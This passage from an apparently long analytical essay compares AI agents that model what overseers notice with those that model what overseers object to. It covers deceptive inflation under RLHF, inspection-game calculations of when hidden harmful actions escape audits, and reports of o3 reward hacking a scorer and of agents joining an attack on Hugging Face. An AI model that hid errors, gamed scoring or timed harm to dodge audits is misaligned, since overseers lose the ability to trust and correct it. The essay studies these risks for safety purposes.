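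In a second example, the assistant has installed Python, a programming language, and can also install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a log that doesn't mention NumPy means either that the installation worked or that the assistant skipped it. With normal logging, a successful installation is worth 6, skipping is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0. The assistant can instead produce a long log that proves success, but the user dislikes reading it, so a success is then worth only 5. If the installation works half the time, installing with normal logging is best, with an average value of 3.

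A user who is 90% confident that silence means success gives a silent log an apparent value of 5.5. The assistant can produce a silent log every time by skipping NumPy, but only half the time by trying to install it, so training favours skipping. If the user is only 10% confident, she values the silent log at 1.5, and training favours the long log, which has an average value of 2.5. Ordinary training doesn't favour the quiet installation at any level of trust. TheValue of a silent log depends on what the reader believes it means, so an assistant that knew only what appears in the log couldn't predict that value.

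### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call the failure in the first CUDA case *deceptive inflation*. The AI works in a way that looks better than the best way, and people overrate its results more than they would overrate the results of the best way. In the opposite failure, *overjustification*, people underrate the AI's results less than they would underrate those of the best way, but the results are worth less. The long NumPy log is an example, as is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting reporting on last week's work. The supervisor is well informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

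They prove that if the way of working that ordinary RLHF favours isn't really the best, and the best one isn't among those it favours, the favoured one must show at least one of these faults. As in the earlier result, each course of events must always produce the same observation. The proof starts from averages over everything the AI might do:

**overestimation − underestimation = apparent value − real value**

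The way of working that training favours has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the best way of working, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so people must overestimate more or underestimate less.

"Deceptive" here refers to an effect on what people believe, and an AI can have that effect without knowing anything about them. Trial and error could find the option with suppressed errors, just as GenProg's search found the empty list. The theorem describes what training rewards but doesn't establish whether the AI has a detection model, an objection model or neither.

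An AI can also benefit from hiding bad news it didn't cause. In another of their examples, an episode begins in a very bad state by chance. The AI could then go through a mildly good state, but this longer route would reveal how the episode began. Training can favour skipping the good state to keep the beginning ambiguous. Similarly, a bookkeeping assistant might not file a claim against a bankrupt supplier that owes the firm money, because the claim would make the loss appear in the monthly statement.

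All of this depends on overseers not knowing how the AI tends to behave. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* proves that an overseer who does know can keep her beliefs *calibrated*, meaning that things she thinks are 70% likely happen 70% of the time, even if the AI withholds information. Lang and colleagues add that if she also reasons perfectly, the average apparent value equals the average real value. A reviewer who knew that the assistant paid an invoice twice in one month out of 50 would judge matching totals correctly on average, though she still couldn't tell which month it was. Lang and colleagues consider this degree of knowledge unrealistic. A reviewer who signs whenever the totals match is closer to observing naively, the term *Observation Interference* uses for taking what she sees at face value.

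### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Ordinary RLHF treats people's choices as if those people had seen everything. Lang and colleagues also ask how much a system could learn about G if it had exact information about what people observed and believed, and could collect unlimited comparisons.

Their *ambiguity theorem* is that it can learn G only up to a constant and up to any change in values that averages to zero under B for every possible observation. The reviewer's values of 10 and −40 gave matching totals an average of 9. Someone with the same beliefs who valued correct payments at 8 and double payments at 58 would arrive at the same average:

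**0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 58 = 9**

One of these two people hates double payments and the other is delighted by them, but they give identical feedback as long as nothing they observe lets them tell the two kinds of month apart.

The theorem's second condition is that the value of a course of events is the sum of the values of its steps. This can remove some of the ambiguity, because the same steps may occur in other courses of events that people can tell apart. The condition is enough to determine G completely in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The user's choices fix only the average value of those two kinds of success. A system could therefore learn to value suppressing errors very highly without contradicting any of her feedback.

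This limits an AI that wants to evade correction as much as it limits developers who want to teach an AI what people value. A bookkeeping assistant that had learned only from a reviewer signing off on matching totals couldn't tell whether the reviewer minds double payments. It would have to learn that elsewhere, such as from text about bookkeeping or from a time when somebody checked the individual payments. So RLHF may leave an AI without a model of what people would object to among the outcomes nobody examines, unless it already had one.

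Lang and colleagues tested whether allowing for partial observation helps, using the two installation examples and a simulated user. One version of the training assumed that the user had seen everything. The other had her exact beliefs built in. They ran each version ten times in each setting, and it reached the same choice every time:

| Setting | Training that assumes full observation | Training that allows for partial observation | Best choice |
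|---|---|---|---|
| **CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion** | suppress errors | suppress errors | install with normal logging |
| **CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion** | install with normal logging | stop after the drivers | stop after the drivers |
| **NumPy, 90% trust in silence** | skip NumPy | install quietly | install quietly |
| **NumPy, 10% trust in silence** | install with a long log | install quietly | install quietly |

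Allowing for partial observation gave the best choice in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory leaves the second CUDA case as ambiguous as the first. The experiment had only a handful of possible states and a user whose beliefs the researchers wrote themselves. It confirms that the calculations work, but nobody has such an exact account of a real overseer's beliefs.

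Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, the error in G shrinks along with the error in the assumed beliefs, so small mistakes about those beliefs would do limited damage. Where there is ambiguity, some versions of G that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring partial observation.

### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an overseer by her beliefs about *features*, such as how many invoices the assistant paid correctly. These beliefs replace probabilities for every possible sequence of payments, which nobody who checks accounts assigns. Each course of events has a true amount of each feature, and the overseer forms a belief about that amount from what she observes. Her feedback is the sum of the believed amounts, each multiplied by how much she values that feature.

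An early experiment illustrates the idea. People trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball and the people watching gave positive feedback because they thought it had succeeded. If a system has an accurate model of what they believed, it can count their feedback in favour of grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

The same method could reveal what people would think of events they never noticed. Suppose the reviewer gives a score of 10 to a month in which she believes the assistant paid ten invoices correctly, and −30 to a month in which she believes it also made one duplicate payment. If each kind of payment has a fixed value to her and these values add up, a correct payment is worth 1 and a duplicate −40. A month with 12 correct payments and three duplicates would then be worth 12 − 120 = −108 to her, even if the totals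 match and she signs without knowing about the duplicates.

For this to work in general, her beliefs must vary enough across observations to separate the features. Lang and Forré prove that if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed in, her feedback determines G completely. If she has never believed that a duplicate occurred, no amount of feedback shows how much she would mind one, unless we already know something else about her values.

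A model with a single feature, "goodness", would also fit any overseer's feedback. It would record how good each course of events really is by her standards (G) and how good each observation looks to her. Lang and Forré find this model unhelpful because anyone who had all of it would already know G. The half that records how good observations look is a verdict predictor, which an AI can learn from feedback.

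The assumptions are still generous. Lang and Forré assume that the overseer can give exact scores, although they also discuss feedback by comparison. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of the features the overseer uses, and suggest building approximate models of people's beliefs from existing large AI models. That would mean giving an AI something close to a detection model to learn what people value, so the two kinds of knowledge would be developed together.

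### What silence can mean

In these formal examples, the same events always produce the same observation. Real reviewers check a payment one day and skip a similar one the next, which makes their feedback harder to interpret.

Suppose the assistant enters 200 taxi rides without receipts over a year and the reviewer sends back 20 of them. If she always acts on her objections, all the assistant learns is:

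**chance of noticing × chance of objecting once noticed = 10%**

She might notice 10% of the missing receipts and object to each one, or notice all of them and object to 10%, perhaps those for rides late at night. Noticing 40% and objecting to a quarter of those would lead to the same number of objections.

Her silence about the other 180 rides means different things in the first two cases. If she always objects, she didn't notice any of the 180 but would have sent them all back if she had. If she notices everything, she saw all 180 and had no objection. A verdict predictor gives a 10% chance of a penalty in both cases, which is right until her habits change. If she checks every ride the following year and the assistant enters 200 more without receipts, she will send back all 200 in the first case and about 20 in the second.

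Cases that she is known to have inspected fully can separate the two. Since she noticed every missing receipt in those cases, the share she sent back is her chance of objecting. Dividing the overall 10% by that share gives her chance of noticing. If she fully inspected a typical sample of 40 rides, the possibilities include:

| Sent back out of 40 | Chance of objecting once noticed | Chance of noticing in general |
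|---|---|---|
| **4** | 10% | 100% |
| **20** | 50% | 20% |
| **40** | 100% | 10% |

These estimates are rough, since four out of 40 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%. They are also biased if the inspected rides aren't typical. A reviewer who inspects rides because they look suspicious will object to more of them than she would to an average ride, which makes her seem stricter and less observant than she is. The assistant also has to know which rides she inspected, so it needs some knowledge of what she notices before it can work out what she objects to.

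A change in her workload is weaker evidence. If she sends back half as many rides in a month when she has twice as much to check, that suggests the penalties are limited by how much she notices. But a busy reviewer may also let things pass that she would normally question.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show how general the problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how the person turns those wants into actions. Any behaviour fits any set of wants if we choose a suitable account of how the person acts on them.

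Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of people's behaviour needn't be the right one, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. Examples are that people are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, or that they are perfectly irrational and want the opposite. Ruling these out requires an assumption that can't be learned from behaviour alone. For the taxi rides, the assumption is that a full inspection leaves nothing unnoticed. An AI that has read a lot about people can draw on many such assumptions, for example that reviewers rarely sign statements they know to be false, so it can be right about the reviewer even if her signatures don't prove it.

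Economists can learn something about attention from choices alone. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay model a person who picks the best of the options she notices, which may not be all of them. They assume that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices.

Suppose the owner of the small firm has three quotes for a printer, at $400, $450 and $700, and picks the $450 one. Then the supplier withdraws the $700 printer, and she picks the $400 one. If she hadn't noticed the $700 printer, withdrawing it wouldn't have changed her choice. So she noticed it and preferred the $450 printer to it. Her choices still don't show which of the two cheaper printers she prefers, because she may have overlooked one of them at some point.

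The method works only when choices change. If she had picked the $450 printer both times, we could not tell whether she had compared all three carefully or looked at only one.

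## What knowing the objections adds when detection is uncertain

An AI can rarely be sure whether its overseers will notice something. Economists have long studied people in a similar position, such as drivers who don't know whether anyone is checking their speed. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats an offence like any other choice. A person commits it if the expected benefit, allowing for the chance and size of a punishment, is greater than what they could get by spending their time on something else.

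Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give a simple version of this rule. Let *g* be the gain from an act, *p* the chance that the authorities detect it and *f* the fine. Someone who cares only about averages commits the act when **g > p × f**. If detection leads to an investigation that ends in a fine only with probability *q*, the rule becomes:

**g > p × q × f**

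Polinsky and Shavell's *q* is the chance that a prosecution succeeds, but the arithmetic is the same if *p* is the chance that an overseer notices and *q* is the chance that the overseer objects.

### Four actions and three agents

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent can take any or all of four actions. It gains 1 point for each action it takes, but loses 20 points if overseers notice the action and object to it. An action is therefore worth taking when the chance of a penalty is below 5%.

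| Action | Chance of noticing | Chance of objecting once noticed | Chance of a penalty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open and harmless** | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.82 |
| **Hidden and harmful** | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.8% | 0.64 |
| **Open and harmful** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | −15.2 |
| **Hidden and harmless** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.996 |

The bookkeeping assistant's double payment, for example, is hidden and harmful.

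Now compare three agents. One has only a detection model and assumes that overseers penalise everything they notice. It expects an open action to cost 0.9 × 20 = 18 and a hidden one to cost 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so it takes both hidden actions. Another has only an objection model and assumes that overseers notice everything. It expects to lose 18 on a harmful action and 0.2 on a harmless one, so it takes both harmless actions. An agent with both models uses the true chances:

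| What the agent has | Actions it takes | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection model only** | both hidden actions | 1.64 |
| **Objection model only** | both harmless actions | 1.82 |
| **Both models** | all except the open harmful action | 2.46 |

The detection-only agent gains 0.82 from an objection model, all from the harmless action in the open. The objection-only agent gains 0.64 from a detection model, all from the hidden harm. So an agent needs only a detection model to get away with hidden harm, and adding an objection model lets it also take harmless actions that people can see.

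The agents' assumptions don't have to be this extreme. The detection-only agent would make the same choices even if it thought overseers object to only a tenth of what they notice. It would act openly only if it put that share below about 5.6%, because 0.9 × 0.056 × 20 is roughly 1.

The ranking of the agents depends on how many actions of each kind are available. With ten hidden harmful actions for every open harmless one, the detection-only agent would do better than the objection-only agent.

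Whether the agent can take every action it likes also matters. If it can take only one, the detection-only agent has no reason to prefer either hidden action, so it may well choose the harmful one. The agent with both models chooses the hidden harmless action, because the gain is the same and the risk is smaller. An objection model can therefore lead even a selfish agent away from harm, as long as a harmless alternative offers the same gain.

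### Doing nothing in the open

An assistant that took only hidden actions might attract attention, because it would never query an invoice or add a note to the monthly statement. The firm's owner might wonder what it was doing and start opening payments to check them. If that raised the chance of noticing a hidden action from 2% to 6%, the expected penalty would be 0.06 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.08, and the hidden harm would no longer be worthwhile.

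A defender of the view that detection is enough can reply that the agent could copy what ordinary assistants do openly. If other assistants add notes to statements and aren't penalized, it can add notes too, without knowing why reviewers don't mind. Copying this open, harmless action would bring its total to 2.46, the same as the agent with both models. A record of 59 past cases, all without a penalty, would be enough for it to be about 95% confident that the chance of a penalty was below 5%.

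This reply seems right for routine work. Copying helps less with tasks nobody has done before, or when the reason an action was acceptable no longer holds. An assistant that paid the year's insurance premium in March because its predecessor did might keep doing so after the insurer had withdrawn the discount that justified it. A list of visible actions that have passed is a crude record of what overseers accept, so the copying agent does learn a little about their objections, though not enough to know what they value.

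### Inspecting a random 5% of cases

Suppose the overseers now pick 5% of cases at random and inspect them fully. Even if they would have missed a hidden action otherwise, they now have a 5% chance of finding it:

**0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069**

The chance of noticing an open action rises only from 0.9 to 0.905. The expected values change as follows:

| Action | Without inspections | With inspections |
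|---|---|---|
| **Open and harmless** | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| **Hidden and harmful** | 0.64 | −0.24 |
| **Open and harmful** | −15.2 | −15.3 |
| **Hidden and harmless** | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The agent with both models gives up the hidden harm and takes only the harmless actions, for a total of 1.81. The objection-only agent was already doing this, so adding a detection model no longer raises the total.

The detection-only agent expects an average penalty of 0.069 × 20 = 1.38 for a hidden action, so it takes no action at all. This prevents harm but makes the agent useless. Unlike its earlier choices, this result depends on the agent's pessimism. If it instead assumes that overseers object to 45.5% of what they notice, the average of 90% and 1%, it expects an average penalty of only 0.63 and takes both hidden actions, although the harmful one now loses on average. The overseers would have to inspect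 about 9.2% of cases to stop it, whereas about 3.6% is enough to keep the agent with both models from the hidden harm. Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on the perceived chance and size of a sanction, not on the true values. An agent that underestimates how often overseers object to a harm is therefore harder to deter.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends some random audits because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. If overseers instead did the same number of inspections but only on cases that looked harmful, they would be more likely to find a hidden harmful action than a hidden harmless one.

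### What has to be true for inspections to work

The calculation assumes that a full inspection always reveals the act. If inspections reveal a hidden act only 40% of the time, the chance of noticing it is about 4%, and the agent with both models again finds the hidden harm worthwhile. It avoids the harm only if inspections reveal the act at least 73% of the time. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which works out the best audit policies for a mathematical model of agents who may misreport, leaves noisy or partial verification an open problem.

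Someone must also have time to deal with what the inspections find. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator who uses AI to detect violations. If there are too few people to review what the AI flags, more detection can produce a backlog instead of deterrence. The false alarm rate then matters as much as the detection rate, because each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

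The penalty also has to matter to the agent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a powerful AI outside human control may not fit this description. Even an agent that minds the penalty will risk it for a large enough gain. In the illustration, if the agent gained 10 from the hidden harm instead of 1, overseers would have to inspect about 55% of cases to deter it. If it gained more than 18, even noticing the harm every time wouldn't be enough. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar limit on fines, which can't exceed what the offender owns, and an AI's overseers may have no heavier penalty than shutting it down.

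The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to language models, using "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. But penalties can shape behaviour this way only if they occur. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a mathematical treatment of large groups of agents, observes that agents who saw others go unpunished would lower their estimate of the risk, so deterrence would wear off unless detection was sometimes real and visible.

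### When the overseers respond

So far, the overseers have inspected 5% of cases regardless of what the agent does. In an *inspection game*, the inspector also has something to gain or lose and chooses how often to inspect.

Suppose that only an inspection can reveal misconduct and that the reviewer always objects to it. Catching misconduct is worth 10 times as much to her as the time and trouble of an inspection, so she will want to inspect only if the chance of misconduct is above 10%. The agent will want to misbehave only if the chance of an inspection is below 5%. If the agent always behaves well, she stops inspecting, which gives the agent a reason to misbehave. The only rates that give neither of them a reason to change are 5% for inspections and 10% for misconduct.

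If the penalty doubles to 40, a 2.5% chance of inspection is enough to make the agent indifferent, so the reviewer inspects half as often. The rate of misconduct stays at 10%, because it depends on what inspections are worth to the reviewer. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, offers this as an explanation for the many field studies that did not find less crime where punishments were heavier. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, argues more generally that when both sides try to outsmart each other, a change in one side's incentives affects only the other side's behaviour. So if catching misconduct were worth 20 to the reviewer instead of 10, the rate of misconduct would fall to 5%. The prediction that heavier penalties leave misconduct unchanged would weaken if they also made the reviewer keener to catch offenders.

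Agarwal and colleagues built a version of this game from two language models, a *solver* that writes code or abstains and an *auditor* that tries to find faults in it. They warn that heavier penalties can deter the solver but also weaken the auditor's incentive to check, so they adjusted both models' rewards during training. The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong answer fell from about 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under each of two fixed sets of rewards. These figures come from one training run per method. On new problems the solver still made fewer errors, but it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than a solver trained on a simple fixed reward. When they trained a solver alone and rewarded it for abstaining, it abstained almost every time, much like the detection-only agent that inspections deterred from doing anything.

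The reviewer can avoid the back-and-forth by committing herself in advance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this *leadership*, where the inspector announces a strategy and sticks to it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, considers an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period. If she commits to a suitable random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as any inspections remain. A reviewer with 20 inspections for 400 payments should therefore draw her sample after the month has ended. Otherwise, an assistant that had counted 20 inspections by the 25th could act without risk of inspection for the rest of the month.

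### Severe penalties

Inspections are expensive, so overseers may be tempted to inspect rarely and punish harshly. Becker describes such a tendency in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when convictions were unlikely but punishments were severe. A 10% chance of losing 20 and a 1% chance of losing 200 have the same average loss, so an agent that cares only about averages would treat them the same. An agent that dislikes risk would fear the rarer, heavier penalty more, and one that likes risk would fear it less.

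Without inspections, heavier penalties affect the three agents very differently:

| Penalty | Detection model only | Objection model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | both hidden actions (1.64) | both harmless actions (1.82) | all but the open harmful action (2.46) |
| **60** | nothing (0) | both harmless actions (1.45) | both harmless actions (1.45) |
| **120** | nothing (0) | nothing (0) | the hidden harmless action (0.98) |

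At a penalty of 20, adding an objection model to a detection model was worth 0.82. At 60 it is worth 1.45, because without it no action justifies the risk. A 2% chance of being noticed is now too high, so the agent has to predict which actions people would let pass even if they noticed them.

At a penalty of 120, even the agent with both models does only harmless things that nobody is likely to see. If it acted in the open, the 1% chance that overseers object to something harmless would carry too high an expected penalty. Very heavy penalties can therefore discourage honest work that overseers would see. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that when courts sometimes find innocent people at fault, people may take more care than the law intended or avoid the activity altogether.

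Overseers also object more strongly to some things than to others. They might correct an assistant that files tickets under the wrong heading and shut down one that steals. Polinsky and Shavell explain that penalties should usually rise with the harm, so that someone who is going to commit an offence anyway has a reason to choose a less harmful one. They call this *marginal deterrence*. It works only on an agent that can predict which offence people would mind more. If a single check exposes every kind of offence equally well, as a tax audit may, a detection model doesn't help the agent choose between them.

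### Late discovery

The 2% chance of noticing a hidden action might cover only this month, and records usually last longer than that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 safeguards and spots a fault in an inspected one 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits.

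If the chance of noticing a hidden action is 2% every month and each month is independent, the values become:

| Time during which someone may find it | Chance of noticing | Hidden and harmful | Hidden and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 month** | 2% | 0.64 | 0.996 |
| **1 year** | 22% | −2.88 | 0.96 |
| **5 years** | 70% | −11.6 | 0.86 |

The hidden harmful action stops being worth taking in the third month, while the hidden harmless one is still worth taking after five years. As time passes, people become more likely to have found a hidden action, so its value depends more on whether they object to it. The person checking may also be replaced over that time by someone with different objections.

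But the months may not be independent. A reviewer who only compares totals will miss the double payment in the fiftieth month for the same reason she missed it in the first. An agent might also care little about a penalty that arrives after its developers have replaced it. Still, harm often gives someone a reason to complain. Polinsky and Shavell note that the victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, which is one reason the law leaves such cases to private lawsuits.

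### Having to explain

Polinsky and Shavell distinguish strict liability, under which people pay whenever they cause harm, from fault-based liability, under which they pay only if they also failed to meet some standard. The detection-only agent behaves as if everything people notice brings a penalty, harmful or not, which is harsher than even strict liability. Many overseers apply something closer to fault-based liability. When they notice something odd, they ask about it and let it go if the answer satisfies them.

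Suppose the reviewer objects to the open harmless action 1% of the time when the agent gives a good reason for it, but 30% of the time when it can't. Without a good reason, the action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 = −4.4. An agent that had only copied the action from others would lose what it had gained by copying. It could copy their explanations too, but a stock answer may not address the reviewer's concern. If she asks why the firm paid a year's insurance premium in March, telling her that the bank processed the payment correctly won't help. She wants to know whether the firm has wasted money, and the assistant has to understand that to know it should mention the discount. An agent looking for a false excuse would need to understand her concern just as well.

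Knowing the objections also affects what an agent volunteers. Polinsky and Shavell show that authorities can get offenders to report themselves by setting the fine for self-reporting just below the expected fine for staying silent. If the usual fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, a $99 fine for self-reporting is low enough. In the illustration without inspections, the hidden harm has an expected penalty of 0.36, so a penalty of 0.35 for reporting would persuade the agent with both models to report it. That agent would not report the hidden harmless action, which has an expected penalty of 0.004. The detection-only agent expects to lose 0.4 on either, so it would report both, and the reviewer would have to work out which one mattered.

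## What experiments with language models show

Each agent in the illustration either assumed that overseers notice everything, assumed that they object to everything, or knew the true chances of both. Language models fall somewhere between these agents, and researchers can find out where by giving a model a short story and asking it about the people in the story.

### Predicting what people are aware of

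*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 stories, with three questions about each. In one story, a shopper called Mary picks up a can of crisps and walks to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable. The right answers are that she doesn't know, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. Psychologists call the ability to work this out *theory of mind*.

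A later version of the paper includes models from 2025. Guessing would give 50% on every question:

| Model | What the person is aware of | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| **GPT-4o** (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |

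When asked whether a person knows a fact that is hidden from them, GPT-5 almost always answers that they don't. But when asked what the person will do, it picks the action that makes sense only if they know the fact more than a third of the time. A bookkeeping assistant with this fault would say that the reviewer is unaware of a double payment and also predict that she will call the supplier about it.

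Models seem to make many of these errors because they don't use what they can already work out. When Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about what a character was aware of back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting the character's actions rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Telling models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at some length about the danger of snakes and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without considering that he couldn't see into the toolbox.

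Small models tested this month still show the gap. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave the same stories to three openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness but only 28.9% on actions and 26.2% on reasonableness. A reminder raised its actions score to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered its reasonableness score to 14.0%, so a fix for one task can make another worse. The researchers also found much smaller gaps on a different test, and one model that was better at applying mental states than at identifying them. SimpleToM may therefore be unusually good at exposing this weakness.

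Newer models don't clearly do better. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 891 SimpleToM questions in *Jev-ToM*, scoring all three kinds together. GPT-5.6-Luna got 49.7% right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0%. Both are smaller models, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. Scores also depend on how researchers choose and present the questions. Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 60% in Gu and colleagues' test, 52% in Saxena and colleagues' and 65% in Chung and colleagues'.

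A model may be highly confident even when it makes these mistakes. Chung and colleagues mainly tested Jev, a model built to choose between set options and give a probability for each. When Jev was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 1.8% of the time on one test of mental states and 34.9% of the time on SimpleToM. An AI deciding whether it could get away with something would rely on this kind of confidence.

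The near-perfect scores on awareness are hard to interpret because the person in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the hidden fact, so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model is unlikely to understand people better, and a tendency to answer "no" would explain the result. *OmniToM* (2026) raises the general concern that models may answer such tests using shortcuts, without tracking what people believe. Adding stories in which Mary opens the can first would help, because a model would then have to distinguish people who know the hidden fact from those who don't.

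### Predicting what people object to

A model that wrongly answers on SimpleToM that Mary will report the mouldy crisps has correctly predicted how she would object if she noticed the mould, but it does not account for whether she notices. It behaves like the agent with only an objection model, which assumed that overseers see everything.

An assistant that made this mistake about its own reviewer would expect the reviewer to object to the double payment and might hold back. This safeguard would be fragile. The reminder experiments suggest that the mistake becomes much rarer once something prompts the model to consider what the person knows, and an AI thinking about how to avoid correction would already be considering that.

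SimpleToM's question about whether an action is reasonable tests whether a model accounts for what the person knew, rather than how well it predicts objections. In one example, Mary pays for a can of mouldy crisps, which is reasonable because she can't see into the can and doesn't know about the mould. A model could predict very well what people find unacceptable and still answer incorrectly by failing to account for what Mary couldn't see.

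In a more direct test, raters read a full description of an act and judge how wrong it is, so nobody has to infer who noticed what. *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of 464 moral scenarios by a version of GPT-3.5 with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Models have improved greatly since, but the result suggests that they could already predict common objections by 2023.

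GPT-3.5 scored only 36.5% on SimpleToM's questions about awareness and 7.6% on those about actions. Taken at face value, the two results suggest that the model could predict what people would object to but was poor at predicting what they would notice. The comparison is loose, though, because the experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5. One version did much better on Chung and colleagues' selection of SimpleToM questions, scoring 55.2% across all three kinds.

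A correlation of 0.95 is also less impressive than it sounds, because when scenarios range from small kindnesses to murder, a model can get a high correlation by putting the extremes in the right order. An overseer's objections mostly concern cases much closer in severity, such as a taxi ride without a receipt and a train ticket filed under the wrong heading. And an average of many people's ratings can't show what one reviewer objects to.

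### What guides a model's behaviour

*BASIS* (2026) points out that a model's success on tests of inferring mental states doesn't by itself show that what it infers about someone guides what it does next. *DialToM* (2026) cites a second test, RecToM, that found a similar gap between inferring mental states and acting on them.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the clearest case of a model acting against an objection it could identify. METR measures what AI systems can do, partly by giving them programming and research tasks that are scored automatically. It found that several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. After o3 proposed one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

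Inattention to the user's wishes can't fully explain o3's behavior, even if o3 thinks about them only when asked, much as models apply Mary's ignorance only after a reminder. METR came close to testing this explanation when it added instructions to one of the tasks and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When the instructions presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences, o3 planned to do so in 14 of 20 runs.

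METR's finding didn't hold on every task, and on some o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also acknowledges that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and o3 may have realised that the scientists were invented. In those cases, o3 might have wrongly predicted what people would object to, or predicted it correctly but not believed it was in the situation described.

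Predicting what people would notice doesn't explain o3's exploits well either. o3 described them openly in its reasoning and output, where a reader could usually see them. The exploits are much better explained by their effect on the score. In METR's tests, they were more than 43 times as common on tasks where o3 could read the whole scoring program as on tasks where it generally couldn't, though METR notes that the first set was also harder and may have differed in other ways. The scores in these tests had no effect on o3, so METR takes the behaviour to be a habit from earlier training, in which similar exploits had presumably earned rewards.

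Much the same seems true of a more serious case this summer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face although they recognised that it was outside their task. It also found that their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a short summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

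These agents were trying to predict what a scorer would detect and reject, and whether people might object was mostly irrelevant to that. An AI can therefore work hard to predict what a check will catch without trying to predict what any person would notice, and knowing that people would object may do little to restrain it.

### A game with knowledge and values

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to separating the two kinds of knowledge. A persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policies. Nine facts describe the policies, and the target doesn't know four of them. The target will choose the persuader's policy if it learns two particular facts, but a different policy if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to decide which facts to reveal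 and which to withhold based on what the target already knows and values.

The first target was a program that responded only to facts. When the persuader could see what this target knew and valued, o3 did very well. When the persuader had to find out by asking, o3 did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. So o3 could use information about another player's knowledge and values, but it failed to collect it.

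People were easier to persuade than the program. With human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders, and the difference was statistically significant when o3 could see what the target knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can work without explicit reasoning about what the other person thinks. Similarly, an AI might win a reviewer's approval with a confident, well-organised explanation without predicting what she would notice or what she would object to.

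Moore and colleagues always revealed knowledge and values together or hid both, so we can't tell from the results which of the two o3 had trouble finding out. A version that revealed only one would be more informative for our question, and would be worth trying with newer models, since o3 dates from 2025.

### Training that raised approval
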